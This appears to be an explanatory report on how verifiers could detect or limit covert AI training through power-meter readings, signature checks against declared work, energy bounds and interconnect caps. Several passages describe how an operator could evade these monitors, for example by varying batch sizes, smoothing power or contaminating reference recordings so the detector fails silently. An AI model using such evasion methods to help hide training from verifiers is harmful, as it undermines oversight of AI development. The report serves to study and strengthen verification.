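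Many existing meters are too slow for recognising training from power draw. Utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), an operator's account of its own training cluster, describes a monitoring system that polls its most important equipment every three seconds at best. A verifier would have to bring its own instrument or use the grid's faster sensors.

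### Hiding from the tracker

An operator who knows about the tracker can try to disturb the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of doing this, across a total of 46 settings, and assumed the operator knew the detector and its threshold. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of the settings. Random pauses between steps, for example, hid at most 24% of five-minute windows and made training take more than two and a half times as long.

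Extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was the only class of disguise that worked well. One form hid 55% of windows and another hid 73%. Neither slowed the chips down, but the model learned less from a fixed amount of text because the batches varied so much in size. Kimpson and colleagues explain this with a formula from earlier research, in which a step on a batch of size B achieves a fraction B/(B + b) of the greatest possible progress, where b depends on the model and data. With b at 14 units, the value they measured, a batch of 14 gives half of the possible progress, while a batch of 28 uses twice the data but gives only two thirds.

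The extra computing was measured directly by training a model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. To match the quality of ordinary training, the first form needed 267% more computing and the second 93% more. Tuning the training settings for each method separately reduced the second figure to 81%. These increases are large, but the model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The formula had predicted 163% for the first form, not 267%, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation. A 93% increase would turn a run of 10²⁴ operations into one of about 1.9 × 10²⁴, which would deter most companies but perhaps not a government that badly wanted the model.

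Hiding most five-minute windows isn't enough to hide a run that lasts for weeks. On the other hand, a verifier who acted on every alarm would accuse an innocent operator about three times a day, since a day has 288 windows and 1% of them give false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows. For each one, they calculated p, the share of innocent windows that scored at least as high, and converted it into

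e = 1/(2√p)

They then multiplied the values of e together and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A typical innocent window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.7. With 5,000 reference windows, the most suspicious window multiplies it by 35, so two in a row would raise the alarm. For an innocent operator, e averages 1, and a theorem guarantees that the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. This holds if the windows are independent, which might not be true of a real building. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 innocent runs set off the alarm within a day.

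| Form of disguise | Windows hidden | Caught within an hour | Caught within six hours | Caught within a day | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
| Second | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

Watching for longer would not catch many of the remaining 13%, because the product did not tend to grow for almost all of those runs. The 13% is also an average over randomly chosen step lengths, some of which were much harder to detect than others, so an operator who knew the detector could probably evade it more than 13% of the time. Kimpson and colleagues did not test combinations of disguises.

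In one test, the training run took a smaller share of the building's power, and the tracker detected it every time. However, smaller training and fine-tuning jobs used the freed power, so the result gives little evidence about whether the tracker could detect a training run inside a large chatbot service. In a separate test of other detectors, unrelated work took half the load, and the detectors still caught every run.

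### What real clusters show

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured false alarms when detecting training from power draw. False-alarm figures now exist for one chip and for a simulated data centre, but not for a real data centre. The simulation's model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which took its parameters from published reports. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part and have not compared it with measurements. Real power recordings are scarce because companies treat them as proprietary. At a webinar held by NASPI (2026), a North American network for grid measurement, an attendee asked for real waveforms from AI training and was told they were "very hard to come by".

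The best public example is *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. It reports power readings from a large training job on H100 racks, in which most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. It describes GPUs drawing close to their rated maximum power during computation and close to idle power during communication. The simulation assumes a drop of only about 30%, so real spectral lines could be stronger than simulated ones. The size of the drop varies, though. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* compares its model with measurements of eight-GPU servers and finds that real servers still draw some power for communication during the dips.

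Frequency is a bigger problem for the tracker, which searches no lower than 0.3 Hz. Choukse and colleagues write that the swings can occur from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on job size. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz. A 70-billion-parameter model that takes five seconds per step on 1,024 H100s would have its line at 0.2 Hz, below that limit.

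The verifier could search for lower frequencies by using longer frames. It might not always need to, because a cycle that switches abruptly between high and low power also produces lines at multiples of its basic frequency. For such a cycle, Krajacic and colleagues give the amplitude of the line at h times the basic frequency as proportional to |sin(hπD)|/h, where D is the share of the cycle spent at high power. If D is 0.8, the second line has 81% of the amplitude of the first. A cycle at 0.2 Hz would then produce a strong line at 0.4 Hz, within the tracker's range, although nobody has tested whether the tracker would find it in a real recording.

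Grid companies may already have some of the missing data. Vanfretti (2026) analysed power swings at a data-centre substation on Dominion Energy's grid in the United States. The swings first looked like a fault in the grid, but longer recordings pointed to a load switching up and down. The analysis did not establish what the computers were doing. The sensors involved, called phasor measurement units, are highly effective for slow oscillations and less accurate for fast ones, according to PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026). They are therefore suited to searching for power swings around 1 Hz.

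More recordings are likely, because regulators fear that these swings could damage the grid. In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, sent grid companies an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It advises them to install continuous recorders at large computing sites and to ask whether each site does training or inference. Together these steps would give researchers the labelled, real recordings they lack, although the labels would come from the operators and much of the data would be confidential. The alert is not binding, but a federal order in July required NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of 2026 (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*), and NERC submitted proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load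 Reliability Requirements*).

For inference, researchers could start with a smaller test and compare the simulated inference with measured GPU power to see whether real services produce lines of their own. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) contains such measurements for both fine-tuning and inference, including a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 with a reading every 20 milliseconds.

### Power smoothing

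The same concern about the grid gives operators an innocent reason to smooth out the power swings that could help identify training. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that rapid swings are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems. One of Malik's sources said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks and that the site installed batteries to steady the load.

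Some methods smooth the power between the grid and the chips. *EasyRider* puts filters and energy storage in each rack, a design its developers tested on a 10-kilowatt prototype. The storage charges when the chips communicate and discharges when they compute, so a meter outside the rack records a nearly flat load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage on this scale, and they accept that it could erase the signal. They propose putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. For storage inside the racks, this would require many sensors in the server room and lose much of the advantage of a building meter.

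Smoothing can also happen on the chips themselves, in which case moving the meter doesn't help. The operator in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* fills the gaps between bursts of training with meaningless arithmetic, drawing up to 800 watts per chip. The paper reports that this completely removed the pulses on a cluster that spanned a region, with less than 3% loss of performance. That is a far smaller loss than any disguise caused in the two detection studies. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a similar hardware function that keeps power above a chosen floor. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of the rated maximum and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%.

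Even smoothed power may contain traces of the cycle. With the GB200's power floor at its highest setting, each chip's power can vary by at least 20% of the rated maximum, because brief peaks exceed that maximum. The tracker measures how far a line stands above its surroundings, so it can detect a faint line if the rest of the signal is quiet. When Kimpson and colleagues partly filled the low phase of each step with other work, the tracker still detected every run. The pulses that disappeared from the operator's power graph might therefore still be detectable, but no one has run a tracker on that data.

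A probe at the chip might tell meaningless arithmetic from training by its faster fluctuations. But smoothing fills the kind of quiet moment that made the optimizer update easy to recognise, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not record smoothed training. This is probably the most important missing experiment, since smoothing may become normal at large sites even where operators have nothing to hide.

A third approach staggers the start times of separate jobs so that their power swings partly cancel. Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, cut the mean-square fluctuation between 0.2 and 2 Hz by 74% in numerical tests, roughly halving the size of the swings, with an average delay of about two seconds. Staggering hinders detection less than the other methods do, because a single dominant run has no other job of similar size to cancel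 its swings.

### Other work with the same rhythm

A line in the spectrum shows that something in the building repeats, and training is not the only work that does. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training in the ordinary sense, then tested them with three detectors that used more evidence than the tracker's score alone. All three labelled every one of the five as training at least 97% of the time:

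- training steps whose updates the operator discards
- calculation of gradients with no update
- a non-AI program that repeats at a similar rate
- a chip's power controller switching back and forth
- inference on requests that arrive in regular bursts

Better analysis of the same readings would not solve this, because no detector can distinguish two loads that produce the same power curve. A faster probe might detect the non-AI program by its lack of an optimizer update, but it could not tell discarded updates from kept ones, because the chip performs both.

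Among workloads that look like training but aren't, the innocent ones matter most, since an operator who wants to hide training has no reason to imitate it. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 whose power controller produced a spectral line at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. In a large cluster, such lines should be weaker relative to the training signal, because the controllers run independently. Inference on a large batch of stored documents is more worrying, since the servers may repeat the same forward pass in step for hours. Researchers who search for gravitational waves keep a list of lines that their instruments produce and discard any signal that matches. A verifier could do the same for each building, but would need access to compile the list, and an operator who knew the list could hide training at the frequencies the verifier ignores.

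The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits small training runs, whose lines the tracker would also find. The verifier can't tell from a line's brightness how many operations a run has performed. To distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one, the verifier needs either an upper bound on the run's total computation, which energy readings provide only loosely, or a comparison with the work that the operator declared. Kimpson has tried such a comparison with recordings of a chip's current.

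## Checking chips against declared work

A training detector tests whether a chip is training. If the operator has declared in advance what the chip will run, a verifier can instead check whether the chip is doing that work and nothing else. This check is harder to cheat because hidden training would have to look like the declared job on that particular chip, whereas it can get past a training detector by looking like any workload other than training.

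### Two ways to use a recording

Scher and Thiergart describe both approaches in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In the default approach, one country records many kinds of work running on its own chips, labels the recordings and trains a classifier on them. It then applies the classifier to another country's chips.

They doubt that this would work between rival states. The monitored country may use different models, different software or even its own chip designs, so its readings may differ from everything in the classifier's training data. A state can also tolerate wasted computing. If training normally keeps chips 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator who halved the speed of training to match inference would need twice the time or twice the chips, and a government might accept that. Scher and Thiergart think verification should aim to make a violation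 require something like a hundred times more resources, for instance by making a forbidden run take a hundred times as long.

Their alternative is the signature check.

1. The operator runs its usual permitted jobs, such as serving a popular model, while an inspector reads the code to confirm what the chips are doing.
2. The inspector records the chips' power draw, network traffic or other outward signs. These recordings are the signatures.
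3. The inspector leaves, and the verifier compares later readings with the signatures.
4. If the readings depart from the signatures, or the operator introduces a new kind of job, an inspector looks at the code again.

The signatures come from the same chips that the verifier later monitors, so the detector does not have to work on unfamiliar hardware. The operator also reveals less than it would under permanent inspection. It could record its signatures with harmless data, because a model should look much the same from outside whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity.

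Inspectors would still see the code for a while. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they live on site, with little contact with their home country, until what they know is out of date, which might take from a few months to a couple of years in a fast-moving field. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips run. Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which the verifier records the signatures on its own hardware. This avoids the visit, but signatures recorded on one machine then have to be valid on another.

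### The template in warhead verification

Nuclear inspectors have a similar choice. They can measure an object to check that it has agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or they can compare its radiation with that of a reference object, called a template. A training detector resembles the attribute check, and a signature check resembles the template check.

In arms control between the United States and Russia, inspectors have mostly verified missiles and other delivery vehicles, counting warheads only indirectly, as Yan and Glaser (2015) explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*. A treaty that limited the total number of warheads would require inspectors to examine individual ones.

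Template matching works in practice. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, that identifies an object from just 16 numbers, each a measure of the gamma radiation in one range of energies. Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, has used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers. Glaser and colleagues add that template matching has worked in experiments without revealing classified information.

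An AI company may change its models, software and mix of customers within a month, and each change could make the old signature useless. A signature check therefore needs new templates regularly, unlike one for a plutonium core, which changes very little in a decade. Each new recording gives the operator another chance to hide undeclared work in it.

### A day of hidden training

Earlier studies identified jobs on supercomputers by their power draw, but nobody in those studies was trying to hide anything. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with a sensor outside the chip, and ran one in November 2026.

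The experiment used one NVIDIA H200 with a probe on its power cable that took about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The prohibited work included undisguised training and five kinds of disguised training, such as training that alternated with inference, ran beside it on the same chip, or had altered timing. Kimpson also recorded non-AI programs.

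The detector works in four steps.

1. It cuts the recording into five-second windows and reduces each to 25 numbers. These describe the pattern of the fluctuations in the current but leave out their size.
2. An isolation forest, a set of 500 trees that split the data at random, gives each window a score. A window that resembles many others takes many splits to separate from the rest, while an unusual one takes few and gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 windows of declared work and nothing else.
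3. A separate recording of declared work, with 170 windows of decode and 170 of idling, sets the threshold. Kimpson placed it so that 95% of these windows scored lower, which gave a threshold of 0.629.
4. In continuous use, the detector scores a new, overlapping window every second. It raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

Kimpson fitted the detector without any examples of training. It still flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training, and it flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference.

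Kimpson then ran the detector over a full day of recordings held back for testing. The day contained 192 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The recording cut four of them short, and the detector caught the other 188. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds, about the shortest possible under a rule that waits for three windows. This median excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. Changing the threshold or the alarm rule within a reasonable range did not change the number of episodes caught.

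The detector raised one false alarm during the same day's 8.8 hours of declared work. This offers only limited reassurance, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, spent just 28 minutes on decode and did no prefill. There were no false alarms during decode, but the recording was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 100 an hour in a cluster of 1,000 chips.

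The gap between permitted and prohibited work was also narrow. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while windows of open training, training beside inference, and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only at the first window of each decode run. But the lowest score in the hardest hidden run was 0.658, and Kimpson estimated that the threshold could reach 0.641 with different calibration recordings.

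Kimpson did not test any disguise designed to beat this detector, or low-rank adaptation mixed with inference, the disguise that worked best against earlier classifiers. These omissions matter more than the narrow gap. The experiment also does not show that a signature check is more accurate than a classifier, since a classifier fitted to labelled examples from the same chip did nearly as well. The advantage of a signature check is that the verifier does not have to guess in advance how the operator will cheat.

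### What counts as a departure

When the chip ran non-AI programs that the operator had not declared, the detector's alarm was on 99.8% of the time. The detector also flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that the chip is training, and a higher score doesn't make training more likely, because training and non-AI work scored in the same range.

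Whether this is a fault depends on the agreement. If it requires operators to declare everything, any undeclared work is a breach, or at least something to explain. If it restricts only training, the same alarm gives an inspector a reason to investigate permitted work. Kimpson argues that requiring full declarations makes the technical problem easier. Abnormal behaviour is hard to spot when normal behaviour could be almost anything, and a complete list of permitted jobs removes that difficulty.

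A complete list could be long. Kimpson's operator declared three activities on one model, but a cloud provider might run thousands of different jobs for its customers. Scher and Thiergart expect most AI chips to spend their time on a fairly small number of popular inference workloads, which would suit large AI companies better than research centres. It is also unclear how finely an agreement would have to define a job, since the same model might need one signature for 16 chips and another for 128. A longer list probably makes the check weaker as well as more expensive, because each new signature widens the range of readings the detector accepts. Nobody has measured how quickly the check weakens as the list grows.

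### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends entirely on reference recordings, which the verifier makes while the operator controls the chip. Kimpson therefore changed the recordings in several ways to see how the detector would fail. In a loud failure, the detector raises alarms during declared work, so the verifier knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, it raises no alarms during hidden training, so the verifier sees the same result that a working detector should give when the operator is honest.

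The reference has two parts, which can fail separately. The detector learns what declared work looks like from the fitting recordings, and the threshold recordings set how unusual a window must be before the detector flags it.

| Fitting recordings | Threshold recordings | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes caught | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
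| Decode only | Decode only | All windows of training beside inference flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode only | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle and about 5% training | Hardest disguise missed completely | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |
| Decode, prefill, idle and about 7% training | Decode, idle | Full fine-tuning missed, LoRA still caught | Few windows flagged | Silent |

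In the second row, someone forgot to record the chip while it was idle. Idling looks nothing like decode, so the detector raises an alarm whenever the chip is idle. This makes the detector useless, but the verifier would find the mistake within minutes.

The failure in the third row is more worrying because it can happen without anyone cheating. The detector has still learned only decode, so it gives idle windows high scores. But half of the threshold recordings are now idle windows, and the threshold has to be high enough for 95% of the threshold recordings to pass. It rises from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training, and the detector no longer flags anything. If idle windows were honestly left out of the recordings the detector learned from, no false alarms would reveal the omission.

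Even a little training in the threshold recordings has the same effect. The threshold is set so that the top 5% of windows score above it. When all 340 windows are genuine, those are the 17 most unusual windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training brings the total to 358, and the top 5% is then almost exactly those 18. The threshold now falls among the training scores, and detection of the hardest disguised run drops to zero. False alarms also become rarer, so the contaminated detector appears to work better than the clean one.

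Including training in the fitting recordings doesn't change the threshold, but the detector learns to treat training as normal and gives it low scores. The effect depends on the kind of training. When ordinary full fine-tuning made up 7% of the fitting recordings, the detector stopped flagging full fine-tuning but still flagged LoRA. Ordinary training had to make up about 60% of the fitting recordings to hide the hardest disguised run completely.

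### Safeguards

The obvious safeguard is to have someone witness the recording. Kimpson's experiment does not test that safeguard, because Kimpson made all the reference recordings and had no reason to contaminate them. A verifier could screen the recordings with a classifier built elsewhere, but the published classifier Kimpson tried, which had learned to recognise disguised training, labelled all the honest prefill as training and would have rejected a genuine reference.

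The recording should also span several sessions. Kimpson fitted a detector to about four minutes of decode from a single run, and it flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that run. The detector fitted to the full reference, which drew on several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first in its run. Five days of stability on one chip is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what happens over months of software updates and ageing hardware.

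After that, the verifier has to keep testing the detector on known training work, because it has no other way to tell whether few flags mean that the operator is honest or that the detector has failed. In Kimpson's recordings, a working detector flagged all the known training, while the one that failed because of the missing idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have revealed the failure.

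The test must resemble the hidden work that worries the verifier. When the recordings used to set the detector's threshold contained just enough training to hide the disguised run that was hardest to detect, the detector still flagged over 99% of ordinary training. A verifier who tested it only with ordinary training would have concluded that it was working. The signature check therefore needs examples of disguised training to test the detector, even if it doesn't need them to build it.

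Verifiers should also test the detector with declared work, by leaving one permitted job out of the reference. If the detector doesn't flag that job, the threshold is probably too high.

### How much could be hidden?

A signature check can show that a chip's current looks like declared work, but it doesn't measure how much computing took place, which a rule with a compute threshold needs to limit. Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator might use compute accounting to show that its verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden run. But an operator could still cheat. To save memory, training software often calculates the same intermediate results twice, so a run that needs 10^25 operations may execute 1.5 × 10^25. An operator might declare the larger number and use the difference for something else.

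Energy could provide an independent limit, since every operation uses some. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead includes cooling, leakage and whatever else the chip uses when it isn't computing. The energy per operation varies, so a verifier can't get the number of operations just by subtracting the overhead and dividing by a fixed figure. On an NVIDIA A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a factor of 25. Most of that difference comes from the number format, since 8-bit arithmetic uses far less energy than 32-bit. The values also matter, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying ordinary numbers. The same power reading can therefore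 come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

### Deriving the limit

The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran. It uses these quantities, with made-up values for a machine that can do 100 operations during the observation period.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | The most operations the machine could do in the period, in the declared number format | 100 |
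| h | Declared work as a share of C | Varies |
| R | The most energy a declared operation might use | 2 |
| r | The least energy a declared operation might use | 1 |
| c | The least energy a hidden operation might use | 1 |
| ΔE | The uncertainty in the overhead energy | 10 |
| γ | How many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format | 1 |

An honest operator who declares hC operations might use as much as R for each of them, plus the highest possible overhead. The verifier has to accept any reading up to that total. A dishonest operator's declared work might really use only r per operation, with the lowest possible overhead. The difference, (R − r)hC + ΔE, is energy that the operator could spend on hidden work without exceeding the accepted total. Dividing by c gives the number of hidden operations, and dividing by C expresses it as a share of the machine's capacity:

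energy limit = [h(R − r) + ΔE/C] / c

Hidden work also needs time on the machine. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a faster number format, the chip can fit γ times as many operations into that time:

spare-capacity limit = γ(1 − h)

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound, which Kimpson and colleagues call β, is the smaller of the two. In the example, β works out as follows.

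| Declared share, h | Energy limit | Spare-capacity limit | Bound, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| 45% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

As a machine's declared work increases, it has less spare time for undeclared work but can use more energy on it unnoticed. Energy is therefore the tighter limit when the machine has little declared work, and time is the tighter limit when it is nearly full. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits meet, which in this example is when the machine is 45% full.

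### What a power meter can rule out

For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has confirmed the declared work's number format, 16-bit. That narrows its cost to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. They measured the cheapest hidden work, in 8-bit arithmetic, at 0.51 picojoules, and the A100 runs twice as fast in that format. The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts, or about 0.13 picojoules per operation at full speed. The limits meet when declared work fills 42% of the machine:

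energy limit = (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

spare-capacity limit = 2 × 0.58 = 1.16

In the worst case, hidden work could therefore equal 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format, or 66% if it also has to use 16-bit arithmetic, as frontier training normally would.

These are upper limits, and real jobs might not reach them. The calculation uses the worst value of each quantity, but a single job might not be able to combine them all. It also uses the chip's published top speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues achieved, the 116% limit would fall to 91%. To measure how much a cheater could hide in practice, they compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy. In each pair, only one run contained hidden operations. The most hidden work that passed the energy test was 41% of the machine's capacity, in a case where the formula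 allowed 72%. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116%.

The upper limit could also be too low for a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the chip's clock speed, but an operator could change it and widen the range of energy use further. The researchers also read energy from the chip's own counter, whereas a meter on the building's supply would add its own errors and variation from cooling and power conversion.

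### Tightening the bound

A verifier who knows more than the meter reading can tighten the bound. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

| Added condition | Worst case |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 116% |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy cost, and knows the original clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a real language model | 7.1% |
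| The chip was warm and had work loaded throughout | 5.9% |

Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it should have used, which nearly closes the gap between R and r. A small gap remains because the verifier's chips differ slightly from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues allow 0.05 picojoules per operation for this, and their measurements on three more A100s were within 2% to 3% of the original ones. Other chip models would probably differ more. With an allowance of 0.2 picojoules per operation, the worst case would be about 54%.

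Re-running helps only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chip during the original run, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage and uses more energy per operation. Otherwise, the worst case stays near 100%. No deployable method can determine the clock speed yet. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might work, since a circuit emits radio waves at the frequency of its clock.

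The other two conditions are assumptions about the operator, which the verifier cannot check with the meter. The original calculation used 0.51 picojoules per operation, which is the energy needed to multiply zeros and so do no useful work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran one layer of a real language model on real text, in 8-bit arithmetic, and found that it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the same spare energy allows only a fifth as many hidden operations. But they tested just two configurations of the layer, and some useful work might take less energy. The last condition excludes the very low overhead of a cold chip with nothing loaded, which is reasonable for a chip that was busy the whole time.

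Even 5.9% could be a lot of computing. A thousand A100s can perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second at their rated speed, and 5.9% of that would reach 10^22 operations, the draft treaty's threshold for approval, in about six days. Reaching the treaty's ban at 10^24 would take about 20 months, compared with a month at 116%. Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole facility, so multiplying the figure for one chip gives only a rough estimate. The estimate suggests that, if every condition is met, energy readings would be more useful for ruling out very large hidden runs than small ones.

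### Why training is still detectable

The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated power-meter readings by looking for a regular cycle in power use. A meter can reveal undisguised training this way even if it cannot rule out a whole machine's worth of hidden computing, because the bound on hidden computing depends only on total energy. A steady load and a load that rises and falls once a second would get the same bound if they used the same energy over five minutes, but the detector can tell them apart.

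The two results also cover different kinds of work. The bound has to hold for any hidden operations the chip could run, even pointless ones arranged to leave no pattern. The detection rate describes training as developers normally do it. A meter can therefore be good at catching ordinary training and still fail to rule out other hidden work. Nor does a high detection rate prove that a building contains no training when the detector finds none, because the rate covers only the kinds of training that researchers tried.

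Kimpson's signature check ignores total energy most completely. Its probe cannot detect a steady current, and its 25 numbers don't include the size of the fluctuations. The check could therefore accept a recording with far too much total energy for the declared work if the pattern matched. Adding an ordinary energy meter would partly fix this, because hidden work would then have to match the declared pattern and stay within the energy limit.

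Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier could also learn more from the power reading itself. Their calculation lets the energy per operation and the overhead change freely from moment to moment, but a real chip can change its power only at a limited rate, and its clock follows rules set by its control software. If the operator also had to declare when each job would run, fewer explanations would fit the reading. They have not yet calculated how much these constraints would tighten the bound.

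## Limiting the links between chips

A verifier can also restrict training without having to recognise it. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a few dozen chips can serve the same model. If a data centre divides its chips into small groups and lets very little data pass between the groups, each group can still answer customers' requests, but the groups cannot efficiently train a model together.

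Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed an early version, the "fixed set", in 2024. A manufacturer would link a small number of chips closely and make them hard to network with others. This would not affect chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, moved the limit from the chips to the network equipment. An operator can fit this equipment to an existing data centre, but inspectors need access to the building to check it.

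This kind of limit reveals very little. It only restricts how much data passes between chips, and the operator can encrypt all of it, whereas the network taps that Baker and colleagues describe intercept the data for analysis. If the limit is physical, the verifier doesn't even need to know how much traffic there was.

### Gradients and tokens

Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference in traffic with DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights. If each group trains a full copy of the model, it has to exchange a full set of gradients at every step. At two bytes per gradient, one copy produces

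671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.34 terabytes. Each group sends that much and receives the same amount back. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic averages about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, or roughly 10¹¹.

For inference, Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow 10,000 tokens per second for each GPU, which is about the most that current hardware achieves with this model, and two bytes per token. For a group of 72 GPUs, that comes to

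72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second,

or 1.4 megabytes. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth. Over a link limited to one megabyte per second, a group would take more than 15 days to send the gradients from a single step.

*AMD Instinct™ Network Traffic, Congestion Trends, and Harmonics in Scale-Out Networks* (Varble and Soundar, 2026) describes the traffic in a training cluster as highly synchronised, unlike the mixed and unsynchronised traffic of an ordinary data centre. Groups of chips that serve customers don't need to exchange data with each other, so a slow link between them does not slow their work.

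### Where to set the cap

Scher and Thiergart based their cap on the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. For most of its training, each copy of the model ran on 128 H100s, and they chose that as the group size. With training steps of 6.2 seconds, each group would have to send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second. They estimated inference traffic by scaling up a published rate of 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs, and got 85 kilobytes per second for the whole group, so training needed 1.5 million times as much.

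A cap anywhere in that gap would cripple ordinary training, but some training methods communicate far less. The best known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 to 500 steps without communicating with the others. The groups then exchange the total changes in their weights, average them, and continue from the result. Developers can also compress the data the groups exchange.

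Scher and Thiergart assume that the groups exchange data 100 times less often and that each exchange is 100 times smaller. The Llama run would then need only 13.1 megabytes per second. They want any forbidden run to take about 100 times longer than usual, which leads to a cap of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second in each direction. That is not much higher than the 85 kilobytes per second needed for inference.

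The combined 10,000-fold saving is a guess. DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges roughly matched ordinary training on a model with 150 million weights. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, it did slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. The hundredfold compression comes from an experiment on fine-tuning a model, not on training one from scratch. Developers might be unable to combine the two savings in a frontier model today, but they might find better methods, which would require a lower cap.

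The groups could also use pipeline parallelism, which divides up the model instead of the text, so that each group holds only a few layers. The groups then pass on a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.1 the list has 16,384 numbers and takes up about 33 kilobytes, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 groups training a much deeper model whose lists have only 5,000 numbers. Under their cap, the groups could process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, which is still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1.

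### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype in July 2026 with two rented servers, each holding two A100 GPUs, and an ordinary 100-gigabit link between them. A small program on each server counted the bytes passing over the link and reported the count every 15 seconds. They fine-tuned two language models, one of them a mixture-of-experts model, across both servers, and then ran text, image and video generation.

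| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, with almost nothing in between |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Text inference | About 10 kilobytes per second |

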